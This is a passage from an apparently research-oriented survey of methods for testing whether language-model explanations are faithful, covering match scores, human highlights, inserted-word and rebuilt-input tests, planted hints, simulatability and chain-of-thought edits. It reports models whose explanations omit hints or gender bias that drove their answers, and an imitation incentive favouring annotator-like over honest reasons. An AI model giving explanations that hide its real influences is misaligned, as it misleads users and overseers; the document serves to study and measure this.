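The size of the incentive depends on how often the model and the annotator have the same reason. Let p be the fraction of items on which they do. Compare two ways of explaining the same decisions. A faithful explainer always reports the model's real reason, while an imitator always gives the annotator's. If a match counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then:

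- Faithful explainer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Imitator: 1
- Advantage of imitation: 1 − p

When p = 0.7, a perfectly honest model scores 0.7 and a perfect imitator scores 1. Anyone who picks models by match score will pick the imitator, and training on the score would push a model toward imitation.

In practice, match scores give partial credit and imitators make mistakes. If giving the annotator's reason scores a on average and honestly reporting a different reason scores m, a faithful explainer whose actual reason is the annotator's in a share p of cases averages p × a + (1 − p) × m. The advantage of imitation is then (1 − p)(a − m). With p = 0.7, it falls from 0.3 when a = 1 and m = 0 to 0.12 when a = 0.5 and m = 0.1. It stays positive as long as p is below 1 and a is greater than m.

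Other simplifications matter more. The calculation assumes that a model has one reason per item and that the reason fits into a sentence, but a network may well use the premise and the telltale word together, or compute something that no short sentence describes. The calculation also treats every departure from the annotator's reason alike. People often give different kinds of reasons for the same e-SNLI item, so a model can reason well and still have a p far below 1.

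When p is close to 1, a match is some evidence of faithfulness. An imitator's explanation is faithful exactly when the annotator's reason happens to be the model's, so a fraction p of its explanations are faithful by luck. If p is 0.95, a reader who trusts matching explanations will seldom be wrong, and has reason to suspect an explanation that departs from the reference. Competent models might have a p this high on problems with a single natural solution. But we can't infer p from the match score, because the imitator scores 1 whether p is 0.95 or 0.05. Estimating p requires comparing human reasons with what the model does.

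### Human highlights as explanations of a model

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) took the words that people had highlighted in six datasets, including e-SNLI, and tested them as if they were the model's own explanation. These highlights would get a perfect match score because they are the reference.

Let P be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Carton and colleagues measured how P changes when the model reads only the highlighted words, and when it reads everything except those words:

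- Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, P(full text) − P(highlighted words only))
- Comprehensiveness = max(0, P(full text) − P(text without the highlighted words))

Both run from 0 to 1. If the highlights captured everything the model used, and nothing else could replace it, both should be high.

The human highlights often were not faithful to the model. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, their comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for much simpler models in five of the six datasets. The same highlights also got different scores at different stages of training, and in some datasets the scores kept changing after accuracy had settled. Since the highlights stayed the same, these changes must have come from the model.

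Annotators caused some of the low scores. In one Wikipedia comment, an annotator highlighted one personal attack but missed another. The highlighted attack was enough for the model to reach its answer (sufficiency 1.0), but deleting it made almost no difference (comprehensiveness 0.001) because the other attack was still there.

The e-SNLI case in the same table is harder to interpret. The premise describes a man who sits on a couch holding a pencil, and the hypothesis is "The man is laying down on the couch." The human highlights mark the clash between "sits" and "laying". They scored 0.999 on comprehensiveness and 0.002 on sufficiency. By the formulas, the model's confidence in its answer must have been at least 99.9% on the full text. Confidence dropped to almost nothing without the highlighted words, so the answer depended on them, but it also dropped to almost nothing with only those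 words.

Carton and colleagues class this as a failure of the metric. Anyone who knows what the words mean can see that a sitting man is not lying down, so the annotator chose well, and the model had not learned the rule. That is a fair defence of the annotator, but the highlights seem incomplete as an account of this model, which could not get from "sits" and "laying" to its answer without the rest of the text.

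The low scores may also arise because a few loose words are an unusual input for a model trained on whole sentences. RoBERTa had a strong bias towards "neutral" on e-SNLI, and a model with that bias may default to it when given only a few words. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on highlighted words alone, its accuracy on such inputs rose significantly for e-SNLI. They also proposed rescaling both measures against the model's output on an empty input, to reduce the effect of such biases. The low scores therefore don't prove that RoBERTa ignored the words people thought important, but they do show that one cannot assume a human highlight describes a given model. Carton and colleagues conclude that human highlights should not simply serve as a gold standard.

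### Where people expect a model to look

Annotators usually explain why a label is right, which is a different task from explaining a model. They might explain the model better if asked about it. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, tested this with Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool a model. Those who succeeded explained both why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

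Prasad and colleagues turned each explanation into a score for every word of the input. In the most careful version, three of the researchers read 60 explanations and marked the words that the annotator seemed to think important. The team then used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word pushed a model's output towards or away from a label. They correlated the two sets of scores and subtracted the correlation for explanations of unrelated items.

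| Model | Agreement with human explanations |
|---|---|
| BERT, base | 0.39 |
| ELECTRA, base | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.31 |
| Recurrent network | 0.29 |
| BERT, large | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA, large | 0.20 |
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 0.04 |

The best agreement was modest, and the large version of each transformer agreed less with people than its base version. Leaving out the very weak bag-of-words model, Prasad and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement and accuracy on these 60 items. They also found no relationship between agreement and performance on HANS, a test set that catches crude rules such as "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, it follows", though they had expected models that agreed with people to do better on it.

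These figures are not estimates of p, because they cover only items that the models got wrong, where we would expect human reasons to fit worst. The explanations also mix reasons for the right label with guesses about the model's mistake, and researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients or some other method best shows what a model used. The models are small and old, so the trend with size may not extend to current ones. Still, this is the right kind of comparison, because it checks human reasons against a measurement of the model. Neither accuracy nor size was a reliable sign of agreement, so someone who believes that p is high for a particular model and task should measure it.

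### What a match score is good for

Match scores are still useful because, once the references exist, anyone can compute them without accessing the model's internals or rerunning the model on altered inputs. With a fixed formula such as BLEU, everyone who scores the same text gets the same number.

Tests of faithfulness have their own problems. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. As Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every faithfulness test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that a language model's answer can change between runs, or because someone removed a comma, which makes it hard to attribute a change to the edit being tested. A defender of match scores can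 reasonably prefer a clear measure of agreement with a reference to a disputed measure of faithfulness, but it is a mistake to treat that agreement as evidence of faithfulness.

The modest question is usually whether the explanation is correct, and references are imperfect evidence of this. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa was more accurate on the words people had highlighted than on the full text in four of the six datasets, though in some cases only after training on highlights. People had evidently marked much of what matters for the task. A model whose explanations rarely match good references may be unable to give correct reasons for its right answers, and a developer would want to find that out without much effort.

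The value of a match also depends on the task. Sen, Samory and colleagues suggest in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that overlap with human highlights can help someone decide whether to accept a spellchecker's correction, but is little help to a moderator judging sexism or hate speech, where people disagree about the concept itself. They also point out that a system meant to discover new patterns need not agree with human intuition. A match score would count a new pattern that differs from the human reference as an error.

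*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) is a framework for testing metrics of free-text explanations. Its first axiom is that a good metric gives its highest score to the reference, which FRAME defines as the label the model itself predicted. If the model answers "contradiction", the reference explanation is the word "contradiction". The axiom is sensible for what Chan and colleagues were studying, which was whether an explanation is consistent with the model's answer, because nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. It doesn't support scoring explanations by their match to a reference explanation in the usual sense, though it might seem to.

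This check is also useful because metrics can fail it. The metrics in the study measure simulatability, which is how much better an observer (here another language model) predicts the model's answer after reading the explanation. Giving the observer the answer should help a great deal. On e-SNLI, it raised accuracy by only 9 points for a pretrained observer, compared with 55 points for one trained from scratch. Chan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the pretrained observer's prior knowledge, which makes it hard to isolate what the explanation contributed. They also acknowledge that their references reveal very little about how a model reasons, and that consistency alone cannot establish faithfulness or plausibility.

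If the axiom were applied to explanations written by annotators, it would hold for correctness, as long as the annotators had done their job well, but it would be false for faithfulness. When the word-spotting model answers "contradiction", the odd remark about "empty" should score higher for faithfulness than the annotator's sentence.

The best argument for reference scoring is that many readers don't need to know how the model reached its answer. Someone who wants to know whether the two sentences about the stick conflict will learn more from the annotator's explanation than from a report that the model relied on particular words. People use explanations this way with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list justification, persuasion, teaching and assigning blame among the purposes of human explanations, though they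 regard the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. If the doctor can check the evidence, it hardly matters what led the model to cite it. A good reference explanation would then be a reasonable standard, although Herrewijnen and colleagues object to relying on a single one where several explanations are valid.

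Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with the rest of the proposal. Both positions can hold, depending on what the reader relies on. An unfaithful but correct argument does little harm to a doctor who checks every piece of evidence, because that doctor relies on the argument itself. But a doctor who skims the argument and accepts the diagnosis because the model seems to reason well is relying on the model. If the diagnosis really came from a shortcut, a high match score would falsely reassure that doctor. This is a realistic worry, since Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

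## Tests that change the input

We can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by changing its input and running it again. Replacing "empty-handed" in the stick item with "carrying nothing" keeps the meaning the same. A model that uses the meaning should still answer "contradiction", but a model that reacts to the word "empty" may well change its answer. If the answer changes, the annotator's sentence about sticks and hands was at best part of the reason for the model's first answer.

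This check is easy because we know which shortcut to look for. With a real model, researchers have to search for input changes that affect the output, or add an influence of their own. The same idea works on images, where a tester can remove an object from a road scene.

### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search. They trained a second network, the editor, to propose short insertions that would change a model's answer. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x. The test then runs as follows:

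1. The model answers x.
2. The editor inserts one or more consecutive words W, which gives a new input x′.
3. The model answers x′ and writes an explanation e′ for the new answer.
4. If f(x′) ≠ f(x) and e′ contains none of the words in W, e′ counts as unfaithful.

The premise about the adult with the stick can be paired with a new hypothesis, "An adult is crossing the street." The right label is neutral, and it stays neutral if the editor inserts "empty" before "street". The word-spotting model changes its answer to "contradiction" and might explain that someone holding a stick is not crossing a street. The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the inserted word, which changed the answer. A model that uses the meaning still answers "neutral", so the editor has to try something else.

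In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." When the editor changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model correctly switched its label from neutral to contradiction, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

Atanasova and colleagues tested four designs, all built on T5-base, a small language model. The designs differ in whether one network or two produce the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation is written for a particular label. As a baseline, the researchers also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The ranges below cover the four designs on e-SNLI, in percent:

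| Source of the inserted words | Items where the answer changed | Of those, explanation omits the insertion | Failures among all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35–39 | 54–60 | 20–23 |
| Editor | 50–60 | 41–53 | 23–27 |
| Either | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 |

When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation left out the inserted text about half the time. The last column is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of insertions tried. Atanasova and colleagues tried four words at each of four positions, and more attempts would probably have produced more failures. They warn against reading the last column as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. Paraphrases do not seem to have distorted the count, since a manual check of 800 items found none.

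A more serious problem is that inserting words can produce odd inputs. In one item, a random insertion turned "a drummer" into "a semi-formal drummer", and the model changed its answer from entailment to neutral. Its explanation was "Not all ragged costumes are disheveled." Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such insertions are often irrelevant or unlike natural data. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edited text lacks coherence.

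The odd wording does not excuse the explanation, because the model had just treated "ragged" and "disheveled" as equivalent. But a model that gives a false reason when the input contains a phrase like "semi-formal drummer" may do better on ordinary sentences. The table gives some support to this, since explanations omitted random words more often than the editor's words. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the random words were rarer in the dataset.

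An insertion can also work indirectly, by making the model focus on a different part of the sentence. An explanation that mentions that part would then be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare with insertions and that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, but they left the question to future work.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Their other test starts from the reasons that the model did give. If those reasons were enough for the answer, an input that contains only those reasons should lead to the same answer. Let R(x, e) be an input rebuilt from the explanation e. The explanation counts as unfaithful if:

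- f(R(x, e)) ≠ f(x)

Many explanations in e-SNLI follow a template, which Atanasova and colleagues used to rebuild inputs from the stated reasons. In one item, people stand talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." From this explanation, the rebuilt premise was "People are talking" and the hypothesis was "They are having a chat." Given this pair, the model answered "entailment", so its stated reason was not enough for "neutral".

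The researchers could rebuild an input for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test items, depending on the model. The answer changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all items, or roughly a fifth of those they could rebuild. On ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that violates common sense, they could rebuild every item, and 23% to 40% of the explanations failed. None of the four designs was consistently more faithful than the others, not even those in which the model writes the explanation first and uses it to choose the label.

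This test would exclude the annotator's sentence about the stick, because each rebuilt sentence needs a subject and "holds a stick" has none. If we add one, the premise becomes "The adult holds a stick" and the hypothesis becomes "The adult is empty-handed." The word-spotting model still detects "empty", predicts "contradiction" again, and passes. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than failing, because a rebuilt input can contain the shortcut as well as the stated reason.

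### Concepts named and concepts that mattered

Explanations usually refer more to concepts in the question, such as a patient's age, than to particular words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole concepts. They also objected that the insertion test examines the explanation of the edited input, which may not show how faithful the model was on the original.

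A language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then sample many answers and explanations, and calculate three quantities for each question x:

- Causal effect of a concept = the average KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited question and its answers to x
- Explanation-implied effect = the average share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that imply the concept mattered
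- Faithfulness on x = the Pearson correlation between these two effects across all the concepts in x

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The correlation is high if the concepts the explanations mention are also the ones that affect the answer.

Here is how this might look for the stick item if both imagined models always give the annotator's explanation. The effects are invented:

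| Concept | Effect on the model that uses the meaning | Effect on the word-spotting model | Share of explanations naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the adult's clothes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the adult holds | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the adult leaves empty-handed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 0.5 | |

The method gives the two models different scores even though they write identical text, which no match score could do. The word-spotting model loses points because the stick has no effect on its answer. The method would still not show that the word "empty" was the trigger, because changing whether the adult is empty-handed changes both the word and its meaning.

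In an example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman, who was now the other applicant, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

They then scored three older models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions. The brackets give 90% credible intervals:

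| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual cases can show what explanations leave out or overemphasize. One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks for the best long-term treatment. For Claude, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), yet no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

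In one question, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. They infer that safety training had made the model cautious when wealth was mentioned, an influence the explanations did not disclose. GPT-3.5 had the best overall score, but its explanations more often left out social bias, so the score alone could mislead someone choosing between the two models.

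Changing concepts doesn't always produce sensible inputs. When Mayne and colleagues changed concepts in the records of breast cancer patients, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. They also criticize changing one concept at a time, because a model may respond to combinations of concepts.

### Planted hints

A tester who adds an influence to the input knows in advance what a faithful explanation might need to mention. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this approach well known. Its tests included prompts that suggested an answer and worked examples in which the same option was always right. The models' explanations often did not mention such influences.

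Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The model reads a question x, writes a chain of thought and gives an answer.
2. The tester picks a different answer L at random and adds a hint h that points to it.
3. The model reads h and x together, writes a new chain of thought c and answers again.
4. If the new answer is L, the score is 1 if c mentions the hint and 0 if it does not. The tester discards all other items.

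For the stick item, the hint might be that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "neutral". If the model switches to "neutral" and writes that the adult may have put the stick down before leaving, it scores 0.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with hints that came from a professor, from metadata or from black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought that accompanied a switched answer did not mention the hint. With metadata and black squares, almost none mentioned it.

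*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared models trained to reason at length with seven ordinary models. The ordinary models rarely mentioned the hint. The reasoning models did better, but how often they mentioned it depended heavily on the type of hint.

Even so, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in only 39% of the answers that the hint influenced. Such percentages depend on the choice of hints, questions and judge as well as on the model.

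The judge's instructions matter because a model can mention a hint without using it. Under one judge prompt in *Lie to Me* (2026), a chain of thought counts as faithful only if the hint was a reason for the answer, so one that mentions the hint and then solves the problem independently does not count. The judge also sees only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning and would miss any later acknowledgment of the hint. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, the judge model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

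Hint tests may also be less useful for current models. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests depend on a weakness that disappears as models improve. If a model ignores a hint, the tester has to discard the item, so the score depends on the few hints that still work. Success on hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in a hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

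### Is leaving out a factor the same as misreporting?

The main dispute about these tests is how to interpret an explanation that leaves something out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network combines a huge number of influences, so any readable explanation has to omit most of them. Atanasova and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation that omits the inserted word in their insertion test may still accurately report other factors.

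By contrast, a chain of thought fails Barez and colleagues' disclosure condition if it leaves out a hint that decided the answer, even if everything else in it is accurate.

To support their view, Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed the hint test and applied tests that erase the written reasoning or make the model unlearn single steps. For some models, more than half of the chains passed one of these tests. They also found that a chain can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write about the adult putting the stick down, and that step might then lead it to answer "neutral". The chain would correctly show the step that led to the answer but omit the opinion that prompted that step.

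They also sampled 128 responses per question. If n of these switched to the hinted answer and c of the n mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is:

- faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint was incompleteness, because the models could mention the hint when they were sampled more times.

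This last argument is weaker than it looks. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). But a reader normally sees one response, and that response would omit the professor 90% of the time. The result shows that the models can report the hint, but it doesn't make the usual explanation more complete.

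The broader point about incompleteness is right, but the hint test penalizes an explanation only for omitting a hint that changed the answer. Without the hint, the model had the same two sentences about the stick and could have imagined the adult putting it down, yet it answered "contradiction". The explanation it gave with the hint may include a real reason for "neutral", but it leaves out why the model switched to that answer. That omission is serious if the reader wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the professor's hint.

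Zaman and Srivastava claim only that an explanation's failure to mention a hint does not by itself prove it unfaithful, which seems correct. Showing that the stated reasons are also false requires further evidence, such as the medical case in which Claude kept citing vital signs that barely affected its answer.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation

In a simulatability test, an observer, either a person or another model, predicts the model's answer with and without the explanation. The test's designers don't have to decide in advance which factor the explanation should mention. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the observer predicts the answer to the input that the explanation is about, from counterfactual simulation, where the observer predicts the answer to a changed input.

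Forward simulation is flawed because an explanation can give the answer away. Many e-SNLI explanations do so through their wording alone. One that begins "Just because" almost certainly goes with "neutral", so an observer can predict that label without understanding the rest. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, and estimate that it occurs in about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI.

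Their correction separates leaking explanations from the others. For each item, they record whether an observer model predicts the answer correctly from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation leaks if the observer succeeds with the explanation alone. The adjusted score, LAS, is then:

- Gain on an item = (1 if correct with input and explanation, else 0) − (1 if correct with input alone, else 0)
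- LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 90 explanations leak and 10 do not, and the observer is right 80% of the time in both groups from the input alone. Adding the explanations raises accuracy to 100% in the leaking group but lowers it to 60% in the other. The unadjusted gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points, but LAS is ½ × (20 − 20) = 0.

Hase and colleagues tested the four designs that Atanasova and colleagues later used. The table shows their e-SNLI results, with LAS in percentage points:

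| Source of the explanation | BLEU | Observer's accuracy with explanation (%) | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 98.36 | 4.31 |
| One network, explanation not based on a label | 19.54 | 93.72 | −15.83 |
| One network, explanation based on its label | 19.41 | 99.97 | 4.34 |
| Two networks, explanation not based on a label | 19.96 | 93.87 | 0.55 |
| Two networks, one explanation for each label | 20.94 | 99.84 | 6.74 |

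The two single-network designs have almost the same BLEU score, but their LAS differs by 20 points. In the design with the lower LAS, the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer. A match score would have missed this, and the observer's accuracy of 93.72% would have made the explanations look helpful.

The adjustment gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so the roughly 3% of human explanations that do not leak determine half of the human score. The observer model is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took its place on 600 items, their item-level gains correlated with the model's at only 0.29.

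Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. Ratings like these measure plausibility, and explanations seem to get higher ratings partly because they repeat the label in other words.

Even without leakage, forward simulation cannot distinguish the two models in the stick example, because their outputs differ only when the input changes. On the original input, both answer "contradiction" and give the annotator's sentence, so an observer who trusts the sentence will predict both answers correctly.

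### Predicting answers to changed questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model answers that they can't, it is correct, but its explanation is a poor guide to its behavior.

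To score an explanation, a language model writes related questions, and people infer from the explanation how the model will answer each one. They set aside any question on which the explanation has no bearing. For the remaining questions:

- Precision = correctly predicted answers / predicted answers

For the stick item, a changed hypothesis might be "An adult is walking away with nothing in their hands." The annotator's explanation implies that a model will answer "contradiction", which is right for the model that uses the meaning but probably wrong for the one that reacts to the word "empty".

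Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

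Across four explanations of the same question, precision was almost uncorrelated with human ratings of plausibility (Pearson 0.012, Spearman 0.021). Raters agreed with one another at about 0.38, so noise in their ratings cannot fully explain the low correlation. Noise in the precision scores may explain some of it, since each score is based on at most ten questions. Still, the result does not support the hope that explanations people find plausible will also help them predict the model.

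Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because an observer might have predicted many of the answers without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations and found that explanations helped both people and model judges. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average, but a stronger judge's rose by only about 15, since it could already predict more answers unaided. The gain also varied with how the researchers changed the question.

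Mayne and colleagues ran a larger study on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They avoided artificial edits by using real records, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two features. To allow for what observers can already predict, they calculated:

- Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the normalized gain is 33%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. The gains also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

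Some explanations were badly misleading. For 6% to 15% of the changed questions, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, contradicting that principle.

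An explanation might help an observer without being faithful, simply because it is a sensible account of the problem. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

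Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It may be, but the difference is small. Another model's explanation achieved roughly 90% of the gain, although that model had no access to the reasoning it was explaining. Most of the benefit apparently came from reasons that different models share or would readily give, so plausible and faithful explanations may tend to coincide on these problems.

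Karvonen and colleagues searched thousands of real user conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

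Observers then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity gave them no advantage over reading the conversation alone, though similar tools had helped find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

The gains that Mayne and colleagues found may not carry over to the behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues selected because it was surprising. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary judgments about heart patients and job records, where the obvious reason is often the right one. A model that misreads a function because of its variable names will probably not give the names as its reason.

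## Tests that change the written reasoning

To run an input-change test, a tester needs some idea of what might have influenced the model, such as a hint or the name of a variable. Without such an idea, the tester can instead edit the chain of thought and have the model answer the same question again after reading the edited reasoning. If the answer changes to match the edit, the written reasoning has some effect on it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it another way.

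Changing the written reasoning works as a test only when the reasoning comes before the answer. The answer can be something other than a label, such as the path planned by a driving VLA. This is a vision-language-action model that reads camera images, writes reasoning and outputs a planned path for a car. A tester can change its reasoning and check whether the path changes. With medical questions, a tester can remove single steps from the reasoning.

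### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four edits that many later studies have adopted. For the chain of thought about the stick, which went from "The adult holds a stick" to "Holding a stick takes a hand", the edits might look like this:

| Edit | What the model reads before it answers again | What the edit checks |
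|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The adult holds a stick. | Whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning |
| Inserted mistake | The adult holds a stick. Holding a stick leaves both hands free. (The model continues from here.) | Whether the model ignores what the reasoning says |
| Paraphrase | The adult has a stick in one hand. (The model continues from here.) | Whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss |
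| Filler text | A row of dots | Whether reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers |

If truncating the reasoning or adding a mistake to it changes the model's answer, that suggests the model was using the reasoning. But a changed answer is a bad sign when the reasoning was only paraphrased, because the meaning is the same.

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model still gave the answer it had given with the whole chain. From this they computed a score that is 0 if no cut ever changes the answer, and that rises the more the answer depends on the sentences still to come. They scored inserted mistakes in a similar way. Four of the eight sets show the range:

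| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions, but on fewer than 10% of the questions in each of three science sets. The reasoning barely raised accuracy on the logic questions, yet the model relied on it more there than in any other set except algebra.

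Filler text did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone could not explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against hidden information in the wording. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the larger model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often predict the answer with confidence before it writes anything.

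They intended each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, not to certify a chain as faithful. Some later researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from the same edits. In their study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain with a single "..." and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed.

*CASE* (2026) describes a method for making reasoning more faithful. It uses two tests, one that edits the reasoning and another that keeps the reasoning fixed but changes the question. If the answer changes in the second test, *CASE* counts this as a sign that the model bypasses its reasoning. This seems harsh, because if the new hypothesis were "An adult is outdoors", the old chain about the stick would be irrelevant and a good model should change its answer.

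### Stance and influence

Newer models write much longer reasoning, and Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a large test for them. For each of 7,186 problems, a language model wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of the tested model's own reasoning and let the model carry on. A judge model then noted which answer each part of the output supported, which they call its stance. An item counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

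- Stance consistency: with and without the planted argument, the reasoning and the final answer support the same option, or the text openly identifies the flaw that made it change course.
- Causal influence: the planted argument changes the stance of the model's reasoning or of its final answer.

They left out items where the planted argument agreed with what the model had concluded anyway, because no change would then be expected.

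For the stick item, the planted argument might be that the adult could put the stick down at any moment, so the label is "neutral". Suppose the model continues this argument, concludes that the premise doesn't settle the question, and then answers "contradiction". The answer is right, but the written reasoning supports "neutral". Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the items failed. The share of faithful items ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, it was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal decisions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a local error in code or mathematics forces the model to change course to finish the problem, while a legal argument can proceed in several defensible ways.

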